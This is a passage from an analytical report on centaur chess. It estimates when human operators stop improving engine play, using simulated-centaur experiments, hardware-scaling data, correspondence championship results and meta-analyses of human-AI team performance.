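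Part of this improvement came from making ten searches instead of one. To control for this, Zahavy and colleagues let the best player search repeatedly with different random choices, and the diverse team still did better. The missing 16 points show that choosing the right answer remained difficult, and a person who could recognise it could have helped. But engines rarely face such puzzles in ordinary games, and the person would also have to avoid rejecting good answers the rest of the time.

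### When the margin is zero or negative

To get a margin for a whole game, let *n* be the number of moves and *K* the cost in points of operating by hand. The model then gives

$$M = n\left[e\,t\,B - (1-e)\,f\,C\right] - K$$

The margin is an expected score difference, which the Elo formula can convert into rating points. It is close to zero when the operator copies the engine's moves quickly and accurately, or often overrides the engine but chooses only between moves that lead to the same result. The crossover point is where the margin is exactly zero, because the gains from good overrides equal the losses from bad ones plus *K*.

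A human can make a strong engine play worse in two ways. The operator may override the engine more often than its error rate justifies, and lose more from the bad overrides than they gain from the good ones. Or the overrides may do no harm, or even help a little, but slips and lost search time do more damage than the overrides do good. An operator who never overrides the engine can therefore still make it play slightly worse.

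An operator who knew that their overrides were harmful could stop making them, so a large negative margin should persist only if people misjudge themselves. Such misjudgement is easy when most games end in draws. In the example with an error rate of 1%, the operator makes about one override per 40-move game that either corrects or introduces a mistake, and four out of five of these introduce one. If the opponent doesn't exploit the mistake, the result looks the same as if the override had been sound. Operators could learn more from a longer engine search after the game than from the score, and experienced operators often analysed their games this way. They may have learned to intervene less, which would bring their margin back towards zero before it became clearly negative. The results of the seven players who used both modes regularly in 2017 are too imprecise to distinguish a harmless operator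 from a slightly harmful one.

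## How large a rating gap makes the human useless?

The crossover point is the engine strength at which the operator stops helping, and it might be expressed as the number of Elo points by which the engine is stronger than the operator. Testing this would mean keeping the human the same, strengthening the engine in steps, and playing many games at each step. Nobody seems to have done that with people, but Shoresh and Loewenstein did something similar with a program that imitates human players.

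### A simulated centaur

Maia, a neural network trained only on human games, took the place of the human. The version in the experiment was rated 1900, well above a typical club player but below a master. Its partner was a network from Leela Chess Zero that had learned only by playing itself. Neither network searched ahead. When they proposed different moves, a "manager" chose which one the team played.

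This splits the operator's job between Maia, which supplies human ideas, and the manager, which decides when to use them. Shoresh and Loewenstein tried several managers. The expert manager was Stockfish 14, which scored both moves and picked the one with the higher score. Another manager started with no knowledge of chess. Whenever Maia and Leela disagreed in a training game, the program played out the rest of the game from each move and trained the manager on the outcomes. This manager received the position but not the proposed moves, so it had to learn whose move to choose in each kind of position.

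The last manager, the oracle, had an exact model of the opponent. It played the game out after each of the two moves and chose the one that led to the better result. No operator could do this in a real game. The oracle served to estimate how much a perfect manager could gain, and the estimate is on the low side because the oracle tried only one continuation per move.

In the first experiment, Maia and Leela were about equally strong. Their opponent was Stockfish 11, searching one half-move deep. Each team played 1,000 games, taking both colours in each of 500 openings. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the Elo formula to the scores.

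| Who chose the moves | Score | Elo gain over Maia alone |
|---|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.3515 | −36 |
| Maia alone | 0.3995 | 0 |
| Expert manager, depth 1 | 0.4775 | +55 |
| Expert manager, best result | 0.501 | +71 |
| Trained manager | 0.5435 | +101 |
| Oracle | 0.799 | +311 |

Choosing at random gave a score between Maia's and Leela's, so mixing two players does not help by itself. With every other manager, the team scored higher than either player alone. With 1,000 games, a score near 0.5 has a margin of error of about 20 Elo points, which is small compared with most of these gains.

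Making the expert stronger hardly improved the team. Stockfish 14 searched up to 15 half-moves deep, and at that depth it would have scored 0.942 playing the games itself, about 555 points better than Maia. As a manager it never added more than 71 points, because it could only choose between two moves that were often both mediocre. It also evaluated each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself, although Maia and Leela would. The trained manager had far less chess knowledge but had learned how its two players played in different positions.

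### What happened when the engine got stronger

Shoresh and Loewenstein then kept Maia the same and replaced Leela with stronger networks in three steps. They also strengthened the opponent, using Stockfish 14 at depths of 4, 7 and 10, so that Leela alone always scored about 0.5. The expert manager searched 15 half-moves deep throughout.

At the first step, both realistic managers still did better than Leela alone. The expert now gained more than the trained manager, and chance alone would produce an advantage like the trained manager's about 3% of the time. At the second and third steps, only the oracle still achieved synergy, and its gain remained considerable even with the strongest version of Leela.

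So there was a crossover between the first and second steps, but the published results don't show the rating gap at that point, because Shoresh and Loewenstein do not report how Maia alone scored against the stronger opponents. A rough upper limit is 555 points, which is about how much better Stockfish 14 at depth 15 was than Maia in the first experiment. The strongest Leela was only level with Stockfish 14 at depth 10, so its lead over Maia should have been smaller.

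Another rough estimate contradicts this. Ken Thompson, who built the chess machine Belle, found that each extra half-move of search added about 200 points at shallow depths, according to Regan. If the same were true of Stockfish, going from depth 1 to depth 4 would add 600 points, and the gap would exceed the upper limit at the first step. But modern engines skip so many moves that their depths are hard to compare with Belle's, and rating differences from separate matches can't be added reliably. The crossover in this experiment could plausibly be at a gap of a few hundred points or at nearly a thousand.

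### Good moves that nobody can pick out

The oracle's results suggest that a much weaker player can still propose useful moves, though rarely. In the unequal teams, the oracle chose Maia's move only occasionally, and Shoresh and Loewenstein conclude that a few decisions made most of the difference.

It is hard to train a manager to recognize when Maia's move is better than Leela's if this rarely happens. If Maia's move is better in only one disagreement out of 50, a manager that always chooses Leela is right 98% of the time. A manager that looks for the exceptions has to override an engine that is seldom wrong, and so risks replacing a better move with a worse one.

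No simple rule identified the exceptions either. Shoresh and Loewenstein compared the positions in which the equal team's trained manager chose Maia with those in which it chose Leela. Its side was ahead by an average of 5.5 points of material when it chose Maia and 1 point when it chose Leela, counting a pawn as one point. The opponent also had fewer legal moves when the manager chose Maia, 26.7 compared with 32.5. Perhaps Leela without search was worse at finishing off won games. But each difference was a weak guide by itself, and a manager that used a simple weighted sum of such features chose the same player every time. A deep network using the same features gained about 50 Elo points, but an operator could hardly do its calculation at the board.

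The oracle's gain probably exaggerates what Maia contributed, because the oracle knew how each move would turn out. If two moves each win half the time, independently of each other, someone who could see both results in advance would win 75% of the time, even if neither move reflected special understanding. A second engine that didn't imitate humans might have given the oracle just as many useful alternatives. Shoresh and Loewenstein tested the oracle only on Maia and Leela, so it is unclear how much of its gain came from human-like judgement.

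#### What a simulated human leaves out

Maia matches human moves a little over half the time. Like human players, it was more likely than Leela to capture, give check and castle in the team games, but it didn't share their reluctance to move pieces backwards. Maia imitates a player choosing a move at a glance, which is a small part of what centaur operators did. It can't prepare an opening, test a plan on the analysis board, compare several engines or decide to spend 20 minutes on a critical move.

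The manager's role was just as restricted, since it could not ask for a third move or let Leela think longer. A real operator would also have had a far stronger engine. The strongest Leela in the experiment only matched Stockfish at a depth of 10 half-moves, while engines in the 2014 Freestyle Battle could reach 35. The experiment therefore leaves out many ways in which humans helped, but its weak engine also makes helping easier.

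Shoresh and Loewenstein's trained manager learned to attend more to pieces than to empty squares, and more to pieces under attack, without being taught how pieces move. They infer that an operator with no understanding of chess would probably fail to achieve synergy. This is compatible with Krakowski and colleagues' finding that ordinary chess ratings barely predicted centaur results, because the players in that sample averaged about 1800 and all knew the game well.

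### What the human was worth in computing power

Instead of asking how far the engine is ahead of its operator, one can ask how much extra hardware would replace the operator. If the centaur margin is *M* and doubling the engine's computing power adds *g* Elo points, the human is worth as much as multiplying the computing power by

$$2^{M/g}$$

The value of *g* depends heavily on how much computing power the engine already has. In *Scaling at 2x nodes (or doubling time control)*, Kai Laskos had Houdini 3 play against copies of itself that examined half as many positions. In *Doubling of time control*, the tester fastgm doubled Komodo 9.3's time in eight successive steps, with 3,000 games at each step. The forum thread *SMP SF Formula* quotes a similar test of Stockfish from before it used neural networks.

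| Engine | What doubled | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|
| Houdini 3 | 2,000 to 4,000 positions per move | 303 |
| Houdini 3 | 4.1 to 8.2 million positions per move | 78 |
| Houdini 3 | time, at 40 moves in 40 minutes | about 55 (extrapolated) |
| Houdini 3 | time, at 40 moves in 2 hours | about 45 (extrapolated) |
| Komodo 9.3 | time, first doubling | 144 |
| Komodo 9.3 | time, eighth doubling | 51 |
| Stockfish | time, average of three doublings from 1 minute per game | 73 |

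Extra time and extra processor cores strengthen an engine by nearly the same amount. In the discussion thread *Stockfish 8*, two copies of the engine played 3,000 games against each other. One used a single thread (a stream of calculation that normally occupies one core), and the other used two threads but had half the time. The copy with more time scored 51%, a lead of only 6 rating points. The gap is larger with eight threads. In the Stockfish test, eight threads added 179 points, while eight times as much time added 218.

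In the Freestyle Battle of 2014, each side had 100 minutes for its first 40 moves. At that speed a doubling was worth about 45 points by Laskos's extrapolation. The centaurs' estimated margin that year was 30 points, so a human was worth

$$2^{30/45} \approx 1.6$$

times the computing power. The interval of −10 to +70 for the margin corresponds to a factor between about 0.9 and 2.9. At one end, the human was slightly worse than nothing, and at the other, the engine would have needed a computer three times as fast to do without one.

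The estimate also depends on *g*. In the thread *Elo points gain from doubling time*, Larry Kaufman, one of Komodo's developers, compared the engine's 64-bit and 32-bit versions on the CCRL list for games at 40 moves in 40 minutes. The 64-bit versions ran almost exactly twice as fast and rated 71 points higher on average. With *g* at 70, the human's contribution falls to a factor of 1.3.

Either figure is small enough to make the hardware differences in freestyle tournaments a serious problem. An engine able to make full use of a second computer would have gained about 45 points, more than the estimated value of the human. The engine Cryptic ran on 16 cores instead of the usual four, which should be worth roughly 75 to 90 points. Its even score against the centaurs fits this calculation, though that may have been a coincidence.

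A given rating margin takes more computing power to replace in slower games. Laskos estimated that doubling the computing power adds 25 points when 40 moves are played in a week. If a human still added 30 points at that speed, an engine would need about 2.3 times the computing power to make up for the human's absence.

### Two grandmasters with an old engine

In the summer of 2014 in California, Tyson Mao and Jesse Levinson gave grandmasters an old engine on an old laptop to see whether human help could make up the difference between it and a modern engine.

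In July, the American grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky played four games against Stockfish 5 with the help of Rybka 3, a 2008 engine. In *Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?*, he put Rybka's rating at about 3050 and Stockfish's at 3290. He lost three games and drew one.

Hikaru Nakamura, then the fifth-best player in the world, played a newer build of Stockfish in August and lost the match 3–1. Only two of the four games were centaur games. Mike Klein reported in *Stockfish Outlasts "Rybkamura"* that Nakamura drew one game and lost one with Rybka's help, then drew one and lost one without it when Stockfish started a pawn down. Nitro, one of the organisers, wrote in *Nakamura vs Stockfish, public match 8/23* that each side had 45 minutes plus 30 seconds per move, with Rybka on a 2008 MacBook and Stockfish on an eight-core Mac Pro. Stockfish had no opening book or endgame tablebases, which should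 have helped the grandmasters.

The two centaurs together scored 1 point out of 6. Based on the rating gaps of 240 and about 200 points, Rybka alone would have been expected to score about 1.3, ignoring the difference in hardware. If Stockfish's computer was effectively four times as fast, that expected score falls to about 0.8. A human who added 30 rating points would raise either figure by less than 0.2, so six games are too few to show whether the grandmasters helped.

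The matches show that the grandmasters came nowhere near closing a gap of 200 points or more. A margin of 30 points would not have been enough either, so the matches are consistent with the Freestyle Battle results. They don't show that a human was useless to an engine in 2014. Testing that would have required Rybka to play the same games alone, or Nakamura to use Stockfish.

Naroditsky's notes are more informative than the score because they describe what he did with Rybka's advice. In the third game, he rejected a knight capture that Rybka correctly recommended and retreated the knight, which gave Stockfish the initiative. In the second, he turned down a pawn capture to avoid tactics, and his later analysis showed that he was right. Forty moves later, he was tired and quickly played a pawn advance that Rybka briefly ranked best. He thought he would probably have drawn if he had waited.

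Nakamura lost in much the same way. He had kept the position closed for more than a hundred moves when he concluded from Rybka's analysis that White was about to break through. He pushed a pawn on move 115, which weakened the squares around his king, and resigned on move 147. An operator can therefore lose by trusting a weak engine as well as by overriding it.

Naroditsky's draw in the fourth game was the clearest human contribution. He chose the King's Indian Defence against Rybka's recommendation because it was the opening he knew best. Stockfish closed the centre, which pleased him because he thought engines handled such positions imperfectly. Stockfish then allowed him to block the position completely and moved its pieces back and forth for about 50 moves while evaluating its own side as clearly better. Engines have since improved in such positions, but in 2014 a grandmaster could still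 judge them better than Rybka and Stockfish.

### The figure of 820 points

*The Rise and Fall of the Centaur* (2026), an online report, puts the current gap between engines and humans at about 820 Elo points when explaining why adding a human became "noise". The figure is Stockfish 18's estimated rating of over 3700 minus Carlsen's peak of 2882, and does not come from comparing an engine assisted by a human with the same engine alone.

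The dates don't fit a threshold of 820 points either. *The Rise and Fall of the Centaur* places the changeover between 2014 and 2017. In 2014, Stockfish 5 was rated 3290, only about 410 points above Carlsen. For 2017, the report lists AlphaZero at about 3450, a gap of about 570. If humans became useless in those years, they did so long before the gap reached 820.

Measuring the gap from the best human is also misleading, because the best human was rarely the operator. Dagh Nielsen was rated 2163 when he won the fifth PAL/CSS tournament with Rybka in March 2007. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, a version of Rybka had reached 2902 on the Swedish rating list the year before. Nielsen was about 740 points weaker than his engine, close to the gap between Carlsen and Stockfish today. The gap was probably more than 1,000 points for the amateurs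 of ZackS. Nakamura was only about 260 points below Rybka, but there is no sign that he improved its results much. These ratings come from different pools, but the difference between the gaps is far too large for that to explain.

The closest thing to a measured threshold applies only to experienced operators in 90-minute games on ordinary four-core computers. These operators probably still helped a little in early 2014, when the leading engines were rated about 3300. If they had stopped helping by the spring of 2017, the threshold was somewhere between about 3300 and the rating the leading engines had reached by then.

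### What moves the crossover point

Even that estimate would change with the time limit. In Cowen's 2013 account, humans were useless in one-minute games but still seemed to help at a day per move. The operators and engines were much the same at both speeds, so the rating gap can't explain the difference. More time also makes the engine stronger, but with diminishing returns, whereas a person with only seconds can barely read the screen.

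Hardware affects how much an operator helps because an engine's rating depends on the computer it runs on. An operator who adds 30 points to an engine on four cores may add less on 16, where the engine is stronger and already finds some of the moves the operator used to contribute.

Skill at choosing between the partners' moves can matter more than the rating gap. In Shoresh and Loewenstein's equal team, Maia and Leela were always 36 points apart, but the outcome ranged from worse than Maia alone when the choice was random to a gain of 311 points with the oracle. A single threshold for the gap would have to assume a fixed level of this skill, and no rating for it exists.

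Because of draws, players with the same Elo lead can lose at very different rates. The chess programmer H. G. Muller gave an example in *Elo points gain from doubling time* in which one player wins 9.9% of games, draws 90% and loses 0.1%, while another wins 10.9%, draws 88% and loses 1.1%. Both score about 55%, a lead of about 35 Elo points, but the second loses eleven times as often. An operator who prevented nearly all of an engine's losses but also gave up a few wins could therefore leave its rating unchanged.

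Comparing the human's contribution with that of extra hardware partly avoids this problem, since draws shrink both *M* and *g*. But a margin of zero in ordinary Elo may only mean that the starting position is too easy to defend, and the margin might reappear in games from unbalanced openings.

Laskos eventually gave up looking for general rules of this kind. He had estimated that Komodo would gain nothing from more time at a rating of 3700 to 3800, and had calculated a rating of about 4870 for a perfect engine. *Doubling of time control* records that he withdrew such statements in 2020 because the results depended on the openings, the opponents and how a rating system treats draws. He added that a perfect engine might even have a lower rating than some imperfect ones. It would never lose, but it would treat all drawing moves as equal, even if some set traps, so it could win fewer games against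 fallible opponents.

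## Do humans still matter in correspondence chess?

If extra time helps the human operator more than the engine, the operator's contribution should last longest in correspondence chess. It is also the only large competition in which people still play with engines. In 2025, the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) started 71 tournaments in which players could earn results towards a title. They attracted 1,000 players from 59 countries (Tani, 2026, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*).

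### Rules and working methods

The ICCF rules (2026) require players to decide their own moves, but let them consult engines, books, databases and endgame tablebases first. They may not discuss a game in progress with anyone else, except teammates in a team event. Under the standard time limit, each player has 50 days for every ten moves. A reply within 24 hours uses no time, and after 20 days on one move, each further day counts double. Once seven or fewer pieces remain, a player can claim the tablebase result.

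The world championship has three qualifying stages and a final. A final normally has 17 players, who all play each other at the same time, making 136 games.

Jon Edwards, an American who won the 32nd championship in 2022, prepared for his final by playing through every game his opponents had ever played. He told Carter (2022), in *GM Jon Edwards 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*, that he had worked 12-hour days for years before and during the final. *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (Edwards, 2023) describes two servers that could evaluate nearly 100 million positions per second.

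In the final, he had Black in half of his games. He looked for the quickest safe draw in these and got it in all eight. His opponents had often chosen lines in which the engine easily found a way to equality, so by his own account he relied heavily on it and contributed little after the opening. With White, he avoided long forced sequences because an opponent's engine could check them to the end. He wanted fixed pawn structures with most of the pieces still on the board. He then searched databases for games with similar structures, worked out where each piece belonged and used the engine to test his plan.

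Wolff Morrow, then ranked ninth in the United States, told Nastasio (2018) in *Talking modern correspondence chess* that he still used a computer from 2008. He sorted candidate moves by piece in a notepad and made the engine examine moves that neither he nor the engine had considered.

### From twelve wins to none

Hans Berliner won the fifth championship with a score of +12, meaning 12 more wins than losses, and finished three points ahead of the field. Edwards's *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) contrasts this result with his own +2. The table adds figures from ICCF's *World Championship 24 Final*, the standings in *27th Correspondence World Championship Tournament*, ICCF's *World Championship 29 Final* and two reports by Gian-Maria Tani, the ICCF official in charge of title tournaments.

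| Final | Years | Winner | Winner's score | Decisive games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5th | 1965–68 | Hans Berliner | +12 | – |
| 24th | 2009–12 | Marjan Šemrl | +6 | – |
| 27th | 2011–14 | Aleksandr Dronov | +3 | – |
| 29th | 2015–18 | Aleksandr Dronov | +3 | 13 of 136 |
| 32nd | 2020–22 | Jon Edwards | +2 | 17 of 136 |
| 33rd | 2022–25 | ten players | +1 | 10 of 136 |
| 34th | 2024– | unfinished | – | 0 of about 57 |

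Berliner's opponents had no engines to catch their mistakes. When Edwards checked his own old games with neural-network engines, he found serious errors in almost all of them.

All ten decisive games in the 33rd final resulted from Dronov's sudden death during the event, not from the play, according to *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025). The ten players who gained these wins each drew their other 15 games and shared the title. If those ten games had also been drawn, all 17 players would have had the same score. Under the rules in force since January 2026, a deceased player's unfinished games normally go to adjudication.

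The 34th final began in December 2024 with only 15 players, because Tani could not find 17 who had qualified and were willing to play. By late August 2026, 54% of the games had finished, all in draws.

The two latest finals have produced about 183 draws and no decisive games, apart from those decided by Dronov's death. When none of *n* games is decisive, the 95% upper limit for the true rate of decisive games is about 3/*n*, which here is about 1.6%. The rate for the 34th final could still turn out higher, because the hardest-fought games usually finish last.

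### How players lost the last decisive games

In the 29th final, seven players lost games, none more than three. The top seven finishers lost none. The losers seem to have simply been outplayed, although the results table doesn't show how any game went.

In the final of the 32nd World Correspondence Chess Championship, Steffen Bock of Germany lost 13 of his 16 games, which accounts for most of the decisive results. He probably stopped playing for reasons unrelated to his positions. In *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*, a thread on the US Chess forum, one member ran a couple of Bock's lost games through Stockfish and found that the final positions were even.

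Only four other games had a winner. Edwards wrote that one of his two wins came from a clerical error. According to a commenter in *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the opponent had entered the wrong move, and Edwards's other win came from a player who quit. Edwards beat only Bock and Miroslav Michálek, so the wrong move must have been Michálek's. That leaves at most three of the 136 games in which one side outplayed the other. Thomas Schwetlick lost two of them, and Edwards says he defended one poorly with Black.

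The wrong move also decided the title. Four players tied for first with 9 points out of 16, and the tie-break gave more credit for beating opponents who scored well. Each of the four had beaten Bock and one other player. Edwards's other win was against Michálek, who finished with 8 points, while the other three had beaten players who finished with 7½. Edwards therefore won the title by a quarter of a tie-break point.

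Edwards also blames some losses on weak hardware. He says sanctions kept Russian players from obtaining powerful computers, and this was the main reason their team finished near the bottom of the Correspondence Chess Olympiad. The evidence from individual events is less clear. Sergey Osipov, a Russian, was one of the three players who tied with Edwards, and three of the ten champions of 2025 are Russian. If hardware did decide many games, that would also suggest that humans matter less.

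### Moves that engines rejected

The clearest examples of outplaying come from earlier events. Edwards beat Evgeny Lobanov, then the Russian correspondence champion, in a tournament that began in 2017. On move 12, Edwards, playing White, made a bishop move that engines and strong players had dismissed because it seemed to lose a knight a few moves later. But once the knight was trapped, he could sacrifice a bishop next to Black's king and win by force. He had written a book about this type of sacrifice.

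Engines rejected the bishop sacrifice even after days of analysis, but when Edwards started them from the position after it, they confirmed that it won. An operator who simply played the engine's first choice would not have found the move. Viswanathan Anand, a former world champion, reached the same position soon afterwards and played a different move.

In another game, a published opening book recommended castling, which led to an ending with an extra pawn. Engines of the time also rated this line highly. But the remaining bishops moved on opposite colours, and Black could block the dark squares and draw. Edwards moved a rook instead, which led to an ending he could win. This position resembles the distant pawn endings in which Dagh Nielsen had learned to distrust Rybka.

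Edwards says both wins came before neural-network engines and writes that "everything has changed" since. He thinks the main hope left for humans may be to build on small advantages through long manoeuvring within a fixed pawn structure.

In the 32nd final, Edwards tried a plan against Osipov that required Black to advance one pawn step by step. By his count, the first of the remaining steps took 37 moves. He believed he could force the next one too, but it would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, and a player can claim a draw after 50. He changed plans, and the game, on which he had spent thousands of hours, ended in a draw on move 119.

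On LessWrong, a commenter called RomanS argued that if no engine would consider such a sequence, it must be worse than the moves an engine would choose. Yair Halberstadt replied that forcing the pawn forward was the only way to try to win, and that Stockfish could not search the 30 moves ahead needed to see that it was possible. Halberstadt has the better argument, since this is the horizon effect again. But the plan did not change the result. Edwards took five days per move on average, and Osipov still held the draw while making almost all of his moves within a day, though he may have worked very hard in that time.

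### Fortresses and other remaining blind spots

A game between two engines in April 2025 shows that a person can still see something a top engine misses. The Spectator Australia's *Man and machine* (2025) describes how Stockfish, playing White, evaluated its position against Leela as almost certainly won. Leela gave up its queen and built a fortress that White's queen and rooks could not enter. Stockfish moved its pieces around for more than 30 moves, then gave up a rook to try to break through. The game was drawn after 132 moves.

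The columnist writes that humans can easily see the fortress, but also reports in the same column that a special version of Leela beat Hikaru Nakamura 14–2 at blitz while starting each game a knight down.

However, the help could also have come from software, since Leela had predicted the fortress. An operator or a program comparing both engines' scores would have detected the disagreement. Either would still have had to decide which score to trust, but a program could do this with a rule, such as checking whether a large advantage ever leads to progress. The game also predates Stockfish 18, which its developers say handles fortresses better.

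One game is not enough to estimate how often such positions arise, and there seems to be no published count. Positions that mislead one engine but not another may be fairly common in analysis and still rarely affect a result. When an engine misjudges a fortress, the stronger side usually misses a possible win and the game is drawn. The mistake in the Lobanov game was more serious because the engines missed a winning attack against their own side. The recent finals suggest that mistakes of that kind now decide very few games between experienced players, though the operators may have prevented some of these mistakes.

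### Two explanations for the draws

Edwards thinks players draw so often because they have all learned to work well with engines and spend enormous amounts of time on their games. He rejects the idea that a casual player with Stockfish on a laptop could do the same. "Were it so simple, let them prove it," he writes. Morrow said in 2018 that "just parroting the engine" could earn a player a decent ICCF rating but would not take them to the top.

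Older results offer some evidence that the human player mattered. Dronov won three of the eight world championship finals from the 22nd to the 29th, according to the list of champions from the American correspondence league CCLA. That suggests real differences between finalists until about 2018, although computers and preparation time could explain them just as well as judgement.

Morrow was less reliable on engines. He doubted that programs like AlphaZero and Leela could catch up with the knowledge in correspondence databases, yet within a few years all the leading engines used neural networks. But he predicted that players would soon be able to choose safe openings and never lose, and the latest finals have largely proved him right.

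Critics think the engine alone is now enough. A reader called arzi, commenting on Nickel's *Not all draws are the same* (2025), wrote that engines play flawlessly and that computer tournaments already do the same thing without people. Nickel, who beat Hydra by correspondence in 2005, puts the draw rate in many tournaments at around 98%.

A preliminary group that began in June 2024 fits the critics' view. According to ICCF, six of its seven players were rated between 1938 and 2410, and they drew every game among themselves, although the Elo formula gives a player with a 472-point lead an expected score of 94%. But the seventh player, rated 1525, lost all six games. That player may have used a weak engine or none, or may have run out of time.

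Draws can't settle the disagreement, because both explanations predict them. Suppose opponents make a losing mistake in 1% of their games, and a perfect operator makes none and always exploits theirs. That operator scores 50.5%, a lead of about 3.5 Elo points. With 16 games in each final, the operator would win about one game every six finals. An operator who contributed nothing and let the engine defend would have nearly the same record.

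People's continued participation is even weaker evidence. The LessWrong post suggests that players would stop if they added nothing, since they could easily test themselves against an engine. One commenter replied that people have many reasons to play, and that winners who merely copied an engine might not admit it. Enjoyment, titles and an interest in opening research could all keep people playing even if they added nothing to the engine's play.

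### The novice test

SimonM, another LessWrong commenter, proposed a more direct comparison between Edwards's whole setup and a "completely untweaked engine being administered by a novice". The novice would enter the engine's first choice every time and make no other decisions. The engine should have hardware as powerful as the experts' and a fixed thinking time.

Players must decide their own moves, but the rules don't seem to prevent them from deciding to follow the engine. Edwards needed more than a decade to reach a final, but a national federation could organise a tournament and invite a novice to play among the grandmasters.

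The experts' work would be helping if a novice playing only the engine's moves lost clearly more often than they did. A novice who drew every game would show only that an engine can defend without help, because the experts might still win more games against weaker opponents. The comparison would therefore need to include some weaker players and count wins as well as losses.

A single tournament would be too small, because 16 draws in 16 games would still be compatible with a true loss rate of up to 17%. Another commenter suggested having 100 correspondence players each play one game against each of the three best engines, with the engines limited to perhaps two hours per move. If all 300 games were drawn, the players' true winning rate would probably be below 1%. The commenter expected the humans to have a slight advantage, at least against Stockfish, by exploiting known weaknesses. Nobody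 appears to have run either test.

Changes being tried in correspondence chess for other reasons could make such a test more informative. Nickel's article announced a tournament of 13 players, starting in November 2025, with a scoring system by the retired physicist Venceslav Rutar. A win counts 5–0, a draw counts 3–1 for the side with more material, and a draw with level material counts 2–2. A player would then gain something from a small advantage. But a reader objected that the side with more material is not always better, and that players would avoid sacrifices. A human might also add points under these rules simply because engines are built to win the game, not to finish a draw with an extra pawn.

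Another ICCF tournament starts games from unbalanced openings, as engine championships do. In the forum thread *ICCF tries to value draws* (Uski, 2025), Harvey Williamson welcomed an event in which 99% of games would not be draws. But if White won nearly all of them, the results would be as uninformative about the players as a series of draws. The most useful openings for a novice test would be those on the border between a win and a draw, with each side playing both colours. An expert could then show an advantage over the unassisted engine by winning positions that it only drew, or by saving positions that it lost.

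## Do teams of humans and AI in other tasks follow the same pattern?

Nobody has run the novice test in correspondence chess, but researchers in other fields often make the comparison it was meant to provide. They measure how well people do a task alone, how well an AI system does it alone, and how well people do it with the system. Few people have done this for chess. Ciancarini and Pareschi mapped 84 recent studies that use chess to examine strategic reasoning and listed human-AI collaboration among the less explored topics.

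### The average across 106 experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviews experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported results for humans alone, AI alone and the two together. It covers 106 experiments from 74 papers, with 370 comparisons in total. Participants included doctors, students and paid online workers. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as in centaur chess.

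To put such different tasks on one scale, they used a measure called Hedges' *g*. Apart from a correction for small samples, it is

$$g = \frac{\text{team's average} - \text{comparison average}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

The AI usually helped the person, with a *g* of +0.64 for teams compared with humans alone. The table compares the teams with whichever member did better alone.

| Experiments | *g* against the better member | 95% interval |
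|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Human stronger alone | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI stronger alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |

On average, there was augmentation but no synergy, though the results varied a lot. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that sampling error explains only about 2% of this variation, so the effect depends on the task and the people.

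In a decision task, participants choose from a fixed set of options, as a chess player does when choosing a move. In a creation task, they produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The gain in creation tasks comes from only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task probably isn't. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work often combines an idea, which a person may do better, with routine filling-in, which the AI can take over. In most of the decision tasks, the human and the AI each worked out a complete answer, and the human then had to choose between them.

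### What happens when the AI is the stronger member

Comparing results by the relative strength of the human and the AI is the closest test of the chess pattern, because the main change in chess was that engines became much stronger than their operators. Choosing a move was a decision task in 2005 and still is, so the type of task can't explain why centaurs' advantage over engines alone shrank.

One experiment in the collection comes close to isolating relative strength. The researchers used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for several tasks. In two of them, the results were:

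| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who were good at a task gained a lot from working with an AI that was weaker than they were. But when people who were barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews worked with a better AI, the team did worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

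This fits the later history of centaur chess but not the earlier part. In 2005–2008, the best teams probably still had an edge over engines playing alone, even though engines were already much stronger than most freestyle operators. Based on the table, we would expect those teams to have done worse than the engines. Operators had advantages that most of the experiments didn't offer, such as months of preparation and the chance to analyze any line with the engine. Their ordinary chess ratings also barely predicted their results, so being good at the task may matter less than knowing where the machine makes mistakes.

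The split also compares different experiments rather than following one group of people as their AI improves, so part of the difference between +0.46 and −0.54 could come from the kinds of task at which AI was stronger.

### Newer AI, and people with practice

Most of the AI in these experiments was not generative. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using almost entirely different studies. AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the data, and the human authors checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. The October 2026 run covers 420 papers. Teams again did better than humans alone (*g* = +0.53) but worse than whichever of the human or the AI did better alone (*g* = −0.35). Without eight outlying experiments, the second figure is −0.20.

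Only 54 experiments measured the AI alone, so the evidence on synergy is much thinner than the number of papers suggests. The collection also excludes unpublished work and preprints, and it probably contains few results from the newest models. The paper reports that augmentation was larger when the AI was the stronger member, but it reports no such effect of relative strength on synergy. The update therefore confirms the average loss more clearly than the split.

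Another criticism is that the participants lacked experience. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, went back to the 74 papers from the first analysis. The typical study had one session, 30 cases and no practice. Only ten studies gave participants the right answer after each case, and without this feedback people can hardly learn when the AI is reliable.

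In studies with feedback, teams did slightly better on average than their better member alone (*g* = +0.12), while in studies without it they did worse (*g* = −0.17). The gap was larger when the AI also explained its answers, at +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. An explanation may make wrong advice more convincing unless people can check how often the advice is right. But the +0.30 estimate comes from only 24 comparisons, both positive estimates are compatible with zero, and no study varied feedback while keeping everything else the same.

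If Berger and colleagues are right, most experiments underestimate how well people can work with AI when they have as much practice and feedback as experienced centaur operators. But practice becomes less useful as the AI improves, because someone who sees 30 cases will learn little about the mistakes of an AI that errs once in a hundred cases.

### Radiologists and doctors

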